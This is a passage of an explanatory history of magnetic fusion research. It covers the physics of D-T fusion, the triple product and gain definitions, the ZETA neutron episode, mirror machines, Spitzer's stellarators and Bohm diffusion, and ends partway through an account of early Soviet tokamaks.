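# Magnetic fusion experiments from the 1950s to the JET record of 1997, and the forecasts of when fusion power would arrive

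## What a fusion experiment must achieve and how its result is measured

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. The products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the difference is released as energy. This process powers the sun. Researchers in magnetic fusion try to get useful energy from it on Earth by heating hydrogen to several times the temperature of the sun's centre and holding it in a magnetic field, away from any solid wall. British physicists began this work in 1946, and by the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union also had large programmes. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a ring-shaped machine at Culham in England, reached 16 megawatts of fusion power, which was less than the heating power put into it. Over the same decades, scientists and officials repeatedly forecast that fusion power stations were twenty or thirty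 years away.

How reasonable a forecast was depends partly on how close experiments had come to producing fusion power at the time. Physicists measure that progress with a few quantities, chiefly the triple product and the fusion gain, which both follow from the balance of energy entering and leaving a hot gas.

### The fuel and its temperature

The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, or D-T fuel for short. A deuterium nucleus consists of a proton and a neutron, a tritium nucleus of a proton and two neutrons. When they fuse, they turn into a helium nucleus, which physicists call an alpha particle, and a spare neutron:

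D + T → alpha particle (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

Each fusion of deuterium with tritium releases 17.6 MeV, shared between an alpha particle and a neutron. An electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt; a keV is a thousand electron volts and an MeV is a million. The alpha particle is electrically charged, so a magnetic field can keep it inside the fuel, where it gives up its energy as heat. The neutron has no charge and flies straight out, carrying four fifths of the energy. A power plant would have to catch the neutrons in a surrounding blanket and use the heat to make steam. The blanket would also contain lithium, which neutrons convert into tritium, because tritium does not occur naturally in useful amounts.

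Both nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to come almost into contact. The chance of fusion rises steeply with collision energy up to about 100 keV and then falls, and outside the range from 20 to 500 keV nuclei have little chance of fusing (Parisi 2025, *Introduction to Stability and Turbulent Transport in Magnetic Confinement Fusion Plasmas*).

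Fusion fuel has to be hot throughout because a nucleus is far more likely to bounce off another than to fuse with it. An accelerator can easily give a nucleus 100 keV, but firing a beam of deuterium at a cold block of tritium would not work as a power source, because each bounce wastes some of the beam's energy. In a gas where all the nuclei are already fast, a bounce passes energy from one to another, and the nuclei can keep colliding until some of them fuse.

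Physicists quote the temperature of such a gas in keV. One keV corresponds to 11.6 million degrees, which Hendry and Lawson (1993), in *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960*, round to 10 million. At 10 keV the gas is at about 116 million degrees, and at 15 keV about 174 million. Temperature measures the average energy, but a minority of much faster nuclei do most of the fusing in a gas at 15 keV. That minority shrinks quickly as the gas cools, and at 5 keV, or 58 million degrees, the same amount of fuel reacts about twenty times more slowly than at 15 keV. This is why fusion is usually said to need more than 100 million degrees. Electrons separate from the nuclei at much lower temperatures than this, so the gas is already a plasma.

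### Holding a plasma in a magnetic field

Without confinement, the deuterium nuclei in a hot plasma would cross a tube and hit its wall in under a millionth of a second, according to an estimate in *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post, 2011). The text dates from 1965, when the United States Atomic Energy Commission had to explain its fusion programme to Congress.

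A magnetic field pushes a moving charge at right angles to both the field and the charge's motion. The charge therefore circles a field line while moving freely along it, in a path shaped like a tightly wound spring. In a field of 5 teslas, roughly a hundred thousand times the Earth's, a 10 keV deuterium nucleus circles with a radius of about 4 millimetres. Coils wound around a long straight tube produce such a field, which stops the plasma from moving sideways but lets it escape from both ends.

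Bending the tube into a closed ring, or torus, removes the ends but makes the field uneven. The coils are closer together on the inside of the ring than on the outside, so the field is weaker on the outside. A circling particle makes a slightly wider turn where the field is weaker, so it drifts up or down. Rudolf Peierls, a theoretical physicist at Birmingham, had noticed this by May 1946. Hendry and Lawson recount that he showed George Paget Thomson, who was preparing a patent on a fusion reactor, that a plain ring of coils would not contain even a single charged particle. The problem is worse in a plasma, because nuclei and electrons drift in opposite directions. The separated charges create an electric field that drives the whole plasma into the outer wall.

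The solution is to twist the field so that each line winds around the ring like the stripe on a barber's pole. A particle following a twisted line spends part of its time in the upper half of the ring, where the upward creep carries it away from the centre, and part in the lower half, where the same creep carries it back. Over a full circuit the two effects cancel.

The main types of machine differ in how they deal with the ends of the tube and the twist of the magnetic field. A pinch drives a large current through the plasma, and the current's magnetic field squeezes the plasma together. A mirror machine keeps the tube straight and strengthens the field at both ends, which turns back most of the escaping particles, although some always leak through. A stellarator, which Lyman Spitzer invented at Princeton in 1951, twists the field with outside coils alone. The first stellarators did this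 by bending the tube into a figure of eight. A tokamak, a Soviet design of the 1950s, twists the field by combining a strong field along the ring, produced by outside coils, with the field of a current through the plasma.

### The power balance and Lawson's criterion

Calculating how well a magnetic field must hold the plasma requires only an account of the power that each cubic metre gains and loses.

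Let the cubic metre contain n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, and n electrons, all at temperature T. The number of reactions per second is the number of deuterium nuclei times the number of tritium nuclei times a factor that physicists call the reactivity and write ⟨σv⟩. The reactivity depends on temperature alone, and expresses how readily nuclei fuse when one averages over all the speeds in the plasma. With E for the 17.6 MeV from each reaction, the fusion power is

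F = (n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩ × E = ¼ n² ⟨σv⟩ E

One fifth of the fusion power F stays in the plasma as alpha heating, A = F/5. The total heating power is A + H, where H is the power that the experimenters supply from outside.

The plasma loses heat in two ways. Electrons deflected by nuclei emit X-rays, which leave the plasma at once. This radiation, called *bremsstrahlung*, amounts to C n² √T, where C is a known constant. The rest of the heat leaks out through the edge of the plasma. Each particle carries an average energy of 3/2 T, so the 2n particles hold 3nT, and dividing that by the energy confinement time τ gives the rate of leakage. A plasma that holds 10 megajoules and leaks 5 megawatts has an energy confinement time of 2 seconds. This time measures how well the plasma is insulated and is not directly related to how long the experiment lasts. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward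 fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that advocates of particular machines sometimes use the pulse length instead, which inflates the result.

When the temperature is steady, gains equal losses:

H + A = C n² √T + 3nT/τ

Alpha heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so their ratio does not depend on density. Below 4.3 keV, or 50 million degrees, radiation exceeds alpha heating however dense or well insulated the plasma is. Physicists call this threshold the ideal ignition temperature.

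Ignition is the state in which the alphas replace all the losses and outside heating can stop. Setting H to zero, dividing by n² and multiplying by T gives the condition

n T τ = 3T² / (⟨σv⟩E/20 − C√T)

The left side is the triple product, which is density times temperature times energy confinement time. At 15 keV the reactivity is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² m³/s. The alpha term in the denominator is then 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ keV m³/s, the radiation term is 0.13 × 10⁻¹⁹ keV m³/s, and 3T² is 675 keV². Dividing 3T² by the difference between the two terms gives a triple product of 3.0 × 10²¹ m⁻³ keV s. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about a million times lighter than the same volume of air, would need an energy confinement time of 2 seconds.

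A rougher argument gives nearly the same number. At 15 keV, one deuterium nucleus, one tritium nucleus and their two electrons hold 90 keV of heat. One fusion reaction gives the plasma an alpha particle with 3,500 keV. The alphas can therefore replace the lost heat if one pair in 39 fuses in the time the plasma takes to lose it. At this density a deuterium nucleus takes some 70 seconds on average to fuse, and one thirty-ninth of that is a little under 2 seconds. Radiation accounts for the small difference between the two results.

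This way of thinking goes back to John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment, who later wrote the history with Hendry. According to *Lawson's magic formula* (Dooley, 2013), his colleagues were optimistic and he wanted to find out for himself how large the task was. His calculation, which he set out in a secret report in 1955 and published in 1957, differs somewhat from the version above. Lawson found the ideal ignition temperature by balancing alpha heating against radiation. He then considered a pulse of plasma that is heated instantly, stays hot for a fixed time and loses all its fusion products, and showed that its energy gain depends on the temperature and on the product of density and pulse length. He judged that a useful system must release more than twice the energy it absorbs, because he assumed that a generator could convert only a third of the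 total output back into useful form. At 15 keV, this requires a density times pulse length of about 8 × 10¹⁹ m⁻³ s.

Lawson left heat leaking through the edge out of both cases. When later physicists included this loss, the energy confinement time replaced the pulse length. "The Lawson criterion" now usually means the condition for ignition, although Lawson was looking for a gain of two. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) recommend the plural, "Lawson criteria", and ask writers to state which gain they mean.

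### Gain, breakeven and the burning plasma

No magnetic machine has come near ignition, the point at which a plasma stays hot without outside heating. Experimenters therefore measure their results by fusion gain, or Q, which is the fusion power divided by the outside heating power put into the plasma. Breakeven is a gain of 1, and ignition corresponds to an infinite gain because the outside heating power is zero.

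The gain also fixes how much of the heating the plasma does for itself. If the fusion power is F, the alphas contribute F/5 and the outside heating is F/Q, so the alpha share is

(F/5) / (F/5 + F/Q) = Q / (Q + 5)

At breakeven, the alphas provide only one sixth of the heating. At Q = 5 they provide half. Above that, the plasma's own reactions heat it more than outside sources do, and most physicists call it a burning plasma. Putting H = F/Q into the power balance also gives the triple product required for each gain. The figures below are for a uniform, perfectly clean D-T plasma at 15 keV.

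| Fusion gain Q | Share of heating from alphas | Triple product needed (10²¹ m⁻³ keV s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (breakeven) | 17% | 0.47 |
| 5 (burning plasma) | 50% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 67% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 80% | 2.3 |
| Infinite (ignition) | 100% | 3.0 |

Breakeven requires about a sixth of the triple product needed for ignition. The requirement rises by little more than half between Q = 10 and ignition. Small improvements in confinement therefore bring large increases in gain in this range, which is one reason designers of large machines care so much about predicting the confinement time accurately.

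Real plasmas need more than the table suggests because they are hot in the middle and cool at the edge, and because they contain helium from earlier reactions and atoms knocked off the wall, which dilute the fuel and radiate. For Q = 10 at about 10 keV, Navratil (2004), in *Burning Plasma Science*, puts the ideal requirement at 2 × 10²¹ and the realistic one at about 3 × 10²¹. A tokamak could meet the realistic requirement with a density of 2 × 10²⁰, a temperature of 10 keV and a confinement time of 1.5 seconds.

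When outside heating dominates, the experimenters decide how much heat enters the plasma and where. In a burning plasma, the heating depends on the plasma's density and temperature, which in turn respond to the heating. The alphas may also set off waves that expel them before they have given up their energy. Navratil regards this as a new kind of physics, with a high chance of surprises. Results from plasmas below breakeven cannot settle how a burning plasma will behave, and according to Parisi, no magnetic machine had exceeded a gain of 1 as of 2025. The experiments that have passed breakeven use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel. The National Ignition Facility in California was the first to do so, in December 2022, with a gain of 1.5 measured against the laser energy that reached the target.

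### Why temperature cannot be traded for density or time

A longer confinement time can make up for a lower density, because the two enter the power balance only as a product. Twice the density with half the confinement time gives the same gain. Temperature also enters through the reactivity and the radiation, so a surplus of the other two cannot make up for too low a temperature, even if the product of all three is unchanged.

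By the ignition formula, the triple product required for ignition is 3.4 × 10²¹ keV s/m³ at 10 keV, 3.0 × 10²¹ at 15 keV and 3.3 × 10²¹ at 20 keV, so the exact temperature hardly matters within this range. At 5 keV the requirement rises to 16 × 10²¹, because the nuclei are too slow and radiation removes more than half of the alpha heating. At 40 keV it is 7 × 10²¹, because the reactivity has nearly stopped rising while the heat needed to sustain the plasma keeps increasing.

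In their 2025 update, Wurzel and Hsu conclude that a higher triple product reliably indicates a higher gain only between about 10 and 30 keV, and that readers should check the temperature behind any triple-product claim. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico that crushes a magnetised column of fuel, exceeded a triple product of 10²¹ m⁻³ keV s, about twice what a 15 keV plasma needs for breakeven. But its fuel was at 2.6 keV, well below the ideal ignition temperature, and its gain was far below 1. The triple product can also be misleading at high temperatures. The tokamak pulse with the highest triple product in their compilation, from 1996, ranks first because its ions were above 40 keV, and JET achieved a higher gain a year later with a lower triple product.

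The triple product also has a practical justification. Between 10 and 20 keV, the reactivity rises roughly as the square of the temperature, so the fusion power rises roughly as the square of n times T, which is the square of the pressure. The magnetic field has to hold back this pressure, and above a certain limit the plasma becomes unstable. Engineers measure how near they are to the limit by beta, the plasma pressure divided by the pressure of the magnetic field. In the worked example, the plasma has 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV and a pressure of nearly 5 atmospheres. The pressure of the 5-tesla field is about 100 atmospheres, so beta is 5 per cent. Because the field limits the pressure, designers choose the temperature that yields the most fusion for a given pressure, which is about 14 keV, rather than the 26 keV they would aim for if density were the only concern.

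Heating the plasma harder also tends to shorten the confinement time. The centre must be hot and the edge cool, so a hotter centre makes the temperature drop between them steeper, and Parisi describes how a steep drop drives turbulence that carries heat outwards. The three factors are therefore not independent in practice, and much of the history of the experiments consists of raising one without losing the gain in another.

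### What goes into the denominator

The value of Q depends on which heating power the fusion power is divided by. Wurzel and Hsu distinguish fuel gain, which counts only the heating power that the plasma absorbs, from scientific gain, which counts all the heating power that crosses the wall of the vacuum vessel. In magnetic machines the plasma absorbs around 90 per cent of that power, so the two gains differ by about a tenth and many authors use them interchangeably. The table above gives fuel gain.

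A larger discrepancy arises in short pulses. While a plasma is still warming up, part of the heating power raises its stored energy instead of replacing losses. Some teams, including JET's, subtract that part from the heating power before calculating the gain. If a plasma produces 10 megawatts of fusion power from 20 megawatts of absorbed heating while its stored energy rises at 5 megawatts, the plain fuel gain is 10/20, or 0.5, and the corrected gain is 10/15, or 0.67. The corrected figure is a fair estimate of what the same plasma would achieve if it could hold steady, but a plasma that is still warming up often cannot.

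Most experiments never use tritium, because it is radioactive and the energetic neutrons from D-T reactions make the machine radioactive too. Physicists usually run on deuterium alone. Deuterium nuclei fuse with one another much less readily, and breakeven would take a triple product of 2.9 × 10²² at 41 keV, about sixty times the D-T figure, even if the plasma also burned the tritium and helium-3 that these reactions produce. Experimenters therefore measure the density, temperature and confinement time of the deuterium plasma and calculate the gain it would have had with D-T fuel, called its equivalent gain. The calculation assumes that a plasma containing tritium would have reached the same conditions, which only a run with tritium can confirm, so an equivalent gain above 1 does not demonstrate breakeven.

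All these definitions leave out energy used or lost outside the vessel. Wall-plug gain is the fusion power divided by the electricity the facility draws to heat, confine and control the plasma. Heating systems waste some of that electricity, about 30 per cent by Wurzel and Hsu's estimate for magnetic machines, and copper magnets can consume much more. Wurzel and Hsu would reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, for a wall-plug gain of 1.

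That is still a ratio of heat to electricity, and a power station must turn the heat back into electricity, which steam turbines do at an efficiency of around 40 per cent. Wurzel and Hsu combine this loss with the loss in heating the plasma. By their formula, a plant gets back 0.4 × 0.7 × (Q + 1) units of electricity for each unit that goes into heating, where Q is the scientific gain. At breakeven (Q = 1) it would recover 0.56 units. It would recover the full unit at a gain of about 2.6, not counting the electricity needed for magnets, pumps and cooling. At a gain of 20, which Wurzel and Hsu take as roughly the minimum for a practical magnetic plant, it would generate almost six units.

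## Why plasma escaped from the machines of the 1950s and 1960s

At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, ignition requires an energy confinement time of about two seconds. The large machines of the 1950s and 1960s confined energy for about a ten-thousandth of a second. Their designers had hoped that heat would leak out only slowly, as particles collided and wandered across the magnetic field. Instead the plasma moved collectively, buckling or churning, and reached the wall long before it was hot enough to be useful.

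### Three secret programmes

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each began fusion research in secret, partly because a fusion machine would also produce many neutrons, which can turn uranium into bomb material. The British work grew out of Peter Thonemann's experiments at Oxford, where he drove currents through gas in a ring-shaped tube. It moved to Harwell in the early 1950s, and the physicists there chose the pinch. They designed their large machine, ZETA, to produce a measurable number of fusion reactions, though not net energy.

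The American effort, Project Sherwood, backed several designs, including pinches at Los Alamos, mirror machines at Livermore and Spitzer's stellarator at Princeton. Spitzer began thinking about the problem in March 1951, when newspapers wrongly reported that Ronald Richter, a physicist working for President Perón of Argentina, had achieved controlled fusion. By 11 May Spitzer had taken his design to the Atomic Energy Commission, and funding began on 1 July, according to *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (Stix, 1998).

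Soviet physicists also started with pinches. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, surprised an audience at Harwell by describing this work openly. Fast pinches in deuterium had given off neutrons, which his colleagues at first took for a sign of fusion in a hot plasma. Then they worked out that the plasma was too cold and that something else had to be making the neutrons.

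By then all three countries had run into the same trouble, and secrecy mostly led them to duplicate each other's work. Richard Post, who started the Livermore group, recalled in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* that people had come to see the problem as long and difficult and thought everyone would gain from sharing information freely. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, gives much the same reason for declassifying the work. The three governments opened their research at a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. At the first such conference, in 1955, the president, Homi Bhabha, had forecast controlled fusion within twenty years. Braams (1974), in *Status of Thermonuclear Research*, wrote that the 1958 reports made it apparent that instabilities would be among the major problems.

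### How a pinch breaks up

In a pinch, the current that heats the plasma also confines it. The strength of the current's magnetic field at the plasma's surface is proportional to the current divided by the radius. If the column narrows slightly at one point, the current stays the same but the radius is smaller, so the field there is stronger and squeezes harder. Where the radius halves, the field doubles and the magnetic pressure quadruples, and the column keeps narrowing there until it breaks.

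In the kink instability, a bend in the plasma grows in a similar way. The circling field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and spread apart on the outside, so the higher pressure on the inside pushes the bend further out. Bishop wrote in *Recent developments in controlled fusion*, a March 1964 review of the American programme, that this instability drove the plasma into the wall within several microseconds.

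Two remedies looked promising in the mid-1950s. One was to add a magnetic field along the tube with outside coils, which stiffens the column because a bend then has to stretch the field lines running through it. The other was to put a metal wall close to the plasma. When the column moves towards the wall, it induces currents in the metal, and their field pushes it back. American theorists calculated that a pinch with both remedies should be stable if its size, current and field were chosen correctly, and the designers of ZETA used both.

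### The ZETA neutrons

ZETA (Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly) had a ring-shaped aluminium tube a metre wide. It started up in August 1957, and its plasma lasted milliseconds, while plasma in earlier pinches had lasted microseconds. On 30 August, running on deuterium with currents of up to 200,000 amperes, it produced about a million neutrons per pulse.

To judge whether these neutrons came from a hot plasma, the team estimated its temperature from the light it emitted. Impurity atoms in the plasma emit at fixed wavelengths, and their motion spreads each wavelength into a band, which is wider the faster they move. The widths suggested a temperature between one and five million degrees, at which the expected number of fusion neutrons was within a factor of two of the number the team counted. But bulk swirling of the plasma also widens the bands, which makes the gas look hotter than it is.

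Hints of the results reached the press in September. In November a spokesman for the Atomic Energy Authority said the indications were that fusion had been achieved, and British newspapers accused the Americans of delaying publication until their own laboratories caught up. *Controlled Release of Thermonuclear Energy* (Thonemann, Butt and colleagues, 1958) appeared in *Nature* on 25 January 1958 and made no strong claim about where the neutrons came from. At a press conference the day before, John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, was also careful, pointing out that instabilities could accelerate deuterium nuclei and so produce neutrons without a hot plasma. Reporters kept asking for his opinion, and eventually he told them he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion. Newspapers then announced that Britain had achieved it. Cockcroft later said on television that for Britain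 the discovery was greater than Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched a few months earlier.

Spitzer had visited ZETA and did not believe the reported temperature. He calculated that the machine fed energy into the plasma too slowly to heat it to five million degrees in the time available. Stirling Colgate, Harold Furth and John Ferguson worked out the temperatures in all the known pinch experiments from the plasma's conductivity, since a hot plasma conducts electricity better than a cool one. Their results were about a tenth of the temperatures inferred from the neutrons.

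Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same hangar as ZETA, settled the matter with a cloud chamber, a vessel of gas in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Neutrons leave no tracks, but they knock protons forward, and he could work out the neutrons' energy and direction from the protons' tracks. The instrument is now in the Science Museum Group's collection, listed as *High pressure hydrogen magnet Wilson Cloud Chamber*.

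Two deuterium nuclei that fuse at rest release a neutron of 2.45 MeV. If ZETA's neutrons had come from nuclei moving at random, those leaving along the current would have had the same average energy as those leaving against it. If an electric field had accelerated the nuclei in one direction, the neutrons travelling that way would have had more energy. For example, a 20 keV nucleus striking one at rest produces neutrons of about 2.6 MeV forwards and 2.3 MeV backwards. In February and March 1958 Rose found a clear difference between the two directions, and it reversed when the operators reversed the current. Most of the neutrons therefore came from nuclei that instabilities had accelerated, which, like a beam fired at a cold target, are no use for producing power.

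Later measurements showed that the original estimate of ZETA's temperature was far too high. Wurzel and Hsu list its ion temperature as 0.09 keV, or about one million degrees. Fusion rates at these low temperatures are so sensitive to temperature that a plasma producing a million fusion neutrons at five million degrees would produce, on average, less than one neutron at one million degrees.

Cockcroft retracted on 16 May 1958 but insisted that ZETA was "doing exactly the job we expected it would do". Harwell had just announced a successor, ZETA II, which was to cost 14 million dollars, reach 100 million degrees and produce net power. The Atomic Energy Authority cancelled ZETA II in February 1959. Work on ZETA continued until 1968, much of it on better ways to measure temperature.

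### How a mirror machine leaks

A particle that moves into a stronger magnetic field circles faster. Its total energy stays the same, so it must move more slowly along the field line, and if the field rises enough it stops and turns back. Particles that travel almost straight along the line get through. If the field at the ends is R times as strong as in the middle, and the particles start in random directions, the fraction that can escape is

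1 − √(1 − 1/R)

A mirror machine with R = 4 loses 13 per cent of its particles at first. That would be bearable if it happened only once, but collisions keep turning other particles into the directions that lead out. At 15 keV and 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a nucleus changes direction substantially within a few hundredths of a second, far sooner than it is likely to fuse. Hotter particles collide less often, so mirror designers aimed for very high energies, and some of them injected particles that were already fast.

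As of early 1964, most of these machines ran into other problems before they reached that limit. At Livermore, physicists squeezed a plasma to about 4 keV, but its fusion rate fell after about 150 microseconds. Bishop attributed this mainly to stray neutral atoms. A fast nucleus that takes an electron from such an atom loses its charge and flies straight out of the field. An Oak Ridge machine that injected ions at 600 keV reached about 10¹⁶ particles per cubic metre, a ten-thousandth of the density needed. End losses were clearest in an open-ended pinch at Los Alamos, which squeezed the plasma with a current in an outside loop. Devices of this kind had reached 1.8 keV, but their discharges usually lasted about 5 microseconds, and the newest one lost particles at the rate expected if they simply ran out of the ends.

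Mirror plasmas were also unstable. In a simple mirror, the field weakens outwards from the middle, so a bulge of plasma can swap places with the field beside it and reach the wall. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Ioffe showed that extra windings could make the field grow stronger in every direction away from the plasma, and experiments at Livermore confirmed that this stabilised the plasma. It was one of the few clear successes of the period, but plasma still leaked out through the ends.

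### Spitzer's plan for the stellarator

A stellarator has no ends, and its field comes from outside coils, so it should have avoided both problems. In his first report, of July 1951, Spitzer calculated that each centimetre of a D-T plasma half a metre in radius, at 100 million degrees, would generate 37,000 watts of fusion power and lose only 530 watts through collisions. He assumed that the plasma would be quiet. In *The Evolution of Stellarator Theory at Princeton* (2001), Johnson, who joined the theory group in the 1950s, calls this the most restrictive assumption of the early work.

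Spitzer proposed four machines and expected the first three to take about a decade. Model A would test whether twisting the field helped. Model B, with a tube 5 centimetres wide, would test heating and confinement. Model C, with a tube 20 centimetres wide, would be a quarter-scale prototype for Model D, a power plant he could hand over to industry. In 1954, with only the table-top Model A running, Spitzer and four engineers produced a design study for Model D. They assumed no unexpected losses and concluded that a plant with about four times the output of the Hoover Dam was feasible.

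Model A, which began work in early 1953, showed what Spitzer wanted, that a tube bent into a figure of eight held plasma better than a plain ring. Princeton built several Model B machines, which heated plasma to about a million degrees, well short of fusion temperatures, by driving a current through it. They confined the plasma poorly. Ellis (1958), in *Lyman Spitzer Jr.'s Stellarator*, reported that a cold, quiet plasma in one of them could keep its particles for ten milliseconds, but that during heating the time dropped to a few tenths of a millisecond. In B-3, the best engineered of the series, the confinement time never exceeded a few tens of microseconds.

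In February 1955 Edward Teller warned that a stellarator would suffer from the same kind of swapping between plasma and field as a mirror machine, and Spitzer cancelled Model C. He revived it after theorists found that helical windings could give neighbouring field lines different pitches, which makes it hard for them to change places. Later tests of such windings on B-3 showed no improvement in confinement.

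Even so, hopes were high before Geneva. Ellis, a physicist on the project, put the cost of Model C at 34 million dollars. The machine was to start in September 1959 and have its full heating equipment a year later. Ellis wrote that it was expected to demonstrate controlled fusion "unequivocally", but cautioned that a working power station was many years away.

### Bohm diffusion

Charged particles circle around magnetic field lines, and collisions move them across the field in a kind of random walk. In a quiet plasma, each collision shifts a particle by about the radius of its circle. Faster particles trace wider circles, but they collide so much less often that a hotter plasma should leak more slowly. Doubling the field halves the radius, which should cut the leak to a quarter.

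The stellarators followed another rule, which the physicist David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s from experiments on electric arcs in magnetic fields. He put the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly particles spread across the field, at

D = T / (16 e B)

where T is the temperature expressed as an energy, e the charge of the electron and B the magnetic field. With T in electron volts and B in teslas, T/(16B) gives D in square metres per second. The time a plasma column of radius a keeps its particles is then roughly

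τ = a² / (5.8 D)

In Bohm's formula, the leak rate is proportional to the temperature, and doubling the magnetic field only halves it. A rough argument shows why. Suppose that waves in the plasma create patches of positive and negative charge. A particle with energy T can climb a voltage of about T/e, so voltages of up to that size can build up across a patch. In a patch of width L, a voltage of T/e makes an electric field of T/(eL), which pushes plasma across the magnetic field B at a speed of T/(eLB). Multiplying this speed by L gives a diffusion coefficient of about T/(eB), whatever the size of the patches. Hotter plasma leaks faster because it supports higher voltages. The argument does not explain the factor of 16 in Bohm's formula.

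Under Bohm's rule, a fusion power plant would have been unworkable. At 15 keV in a field of 5 teslas, a plasma with a radius of one metre would hold its particles for less than a thousandth of a second, compared with more than two hours if collisions were the only cause of loss. Holding them for two seconds would require a plasma over 90 metres across.

Spitzer saw the danger from the start and cited Bohm's result in his second report, eight days after the first. According to Stix, B-3 later lost plasma at about three times the Bohm rate under a wide range of conditions. The Princeton physicists called this loss "pumpout".

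Model C started in 1961, about two years late. By 1964 a device that drew off the outer layer of plasma had almost removed the impurities. The plasma, at up to about 0.05 keV, kept its energy for about 0.5 milliseconds, over ten times longer than in the smaller machines. Bishop hoped that radio waves would heat the ions above 1 keV despite the pumpout, but admitted that nobody really understood the losses. Across many experiments, the confinement time rose in proportion to the magnetic field and fell in proportion to the temperature, as Bohm's formula predicts. According to Stix, the average ion temperature had reached 0.4 keV by 1969, about a twentieth of the 100 million degrees that Spitzer had aimed for.

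Wurzel and Hsu give the following values for the two machines. The last row is for breakeven in an ideal D-T plasma.

| | Ion temperature (keV) | Density (m⁻³) | Energy confinement time | Triple product (m⁻³ keV s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, 1957 | 0.09 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 0.1 ms | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Model C, 1969 | 0.2 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1 ms | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Breakeven | 15 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 310 ms | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |

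ZETA fell short of the breakeven triple product by a factor of about 500,000, and Model C by nearly five million. ZETA's triple product was higher because its plasma was twenty times denser. Wurzel and Hsu inferred Model C's ion temperature from its electron temperature, but even Stix's higher figure would only double Model C's triple product. For a column 5 centimetres in radius at Model C's usual field of 3.5 teslas, Bohm's formula predicts a confinement time of 0.12 milliseconds at 0.2 keV, very close to the time in the table.

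Researchers at Princeton looked for a fault in the magnetic field that might have let plasma leak to the wall. They traced the field lines with an electron beam and found no flaw large enough to explain the losses. After the Soviet T-3 tokamak reached much higher temperatures, they rebuilt their Model C stellarator as a tokamak and gave up stellarators. Spitzer had considered that arrangement in January 1952 but rejected it because he thought the large plasma current would be impossible to sustain and would probably set off oscillations.

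## How tokamaks kept plasma hot for longer, 1968 to 1984

The tokamak relies on the large plasma current that Spitzer distrusted. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that a tokamak called T-3 had heated electrons to 10 million degrees, and its plasma turned out to hold energy about twenty times longer than Bohm's rule predicted. Most magnetic fusion laboratories switched to tokamaks within a few years. By 1984 they had raised the energy confinement time from about 3 milliseconds to more than 50. No theory could predict how fast a plasma would lose heat, so they designed each machine using formulas fitted to earlier results, and one of those formulas gave badly wrong predictions.

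### How a tokamak works

In a tokamak, coils wound around a ring-shaped vessel produce a strong magnetic field that runs the long way round the ring. A changing current in a coil through the hole of the ring induces a voltage in the plasma, as in a transformer, that drives a current around the ring. This current produces a second magnetic field, which circles the plasma the short way. Together the two fields make field lines that twist around the ring, which cancels the particles' drift. A weaker vertical field stops the ring of current from expanding.

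The current also heats the plasma, as it would heat a wire. But the transformer works only while its own current is changing, so a tokamak that depends on it has to run in pulses.

Like ZETA, a tokamak combines a current with a magnetic field along the ring, but the current's field is much weaker than the field along the ring, whereas in ZETA it was stronger. T-3 had a field of 2.5 teslas along the ring, and its current of 85,000 amperes produced a field of only about 0.11 teslas at the edge of the plasma. The strong field along the ring stiffens the plasma against the kinks that destroyed the pinches.

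This protection has a limit, which physicists express through the safety factor, q. It is the number of times a field line travels the long way round the ring for each turn it makes the short way. At the edge of a thin ring with a round cross-section,

q = 2π a² B / (μ₀ R I)

where a is the radius of the plasma's cross-section, R the radius of the ring, B the field along the ring, I the plasma current and μ₀ a constant of nature. In T-3 the ring had a radius of 1 metre and the plasma a radius of about 15 centimetres, so q was about 3.3.

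If q falls to 1, a field line closes on itself after one trip around the ring. A kink with the same pitch can then grow without bending the field lines, so their stiffness no longer resists it. Vitaly Shafranov in Moscow and Martin Kruskal at Princeton both derived this limit in the 1950s. In practice, tokamaks need q above 2 at the edge, and many run near 3. In T-3, q at the edge falls to 2 at a current of about 140,000 amperes. Running more current at the same q requires a stronger field or a fatter plasma.

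If the current or the density is too high, the plasma can disrupt, suddenly losing its heat and then its current. *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* (Smirnov, 2009) dates the first observation of major disruptions to 1963, on the TM-2 tokamak. Later X-ray measurements on T-4 showed the central temperature collapsing within 10 to 50 microseconds just before a disruption.

### From T-1 to the Novosibirsk conference

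Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, who were working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, proposed a ring with a strong external magnetic field in October 1950. Pinches soon looked like a quicker route, and only a small group under Igor Golovin and Natan Yavlinsky kept working on the ring. Their early plasmas stayed at 10 to 30 electron volts, according to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001). The discharge evaporated material from the ceramic walls, and these impurities radiated the heat away.

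T-1, which started in 1958, had an all-metal vessel but still lost most of its heat as ultraviolet light from impurities. In T-2 the builders added a metal liner, which they could bake at up to 550 °C to drive off gas, and a diaphragm that kept the plasma away from the wall. In stable pulses, radiation then carried off no more than 30 per cent of the heating power.

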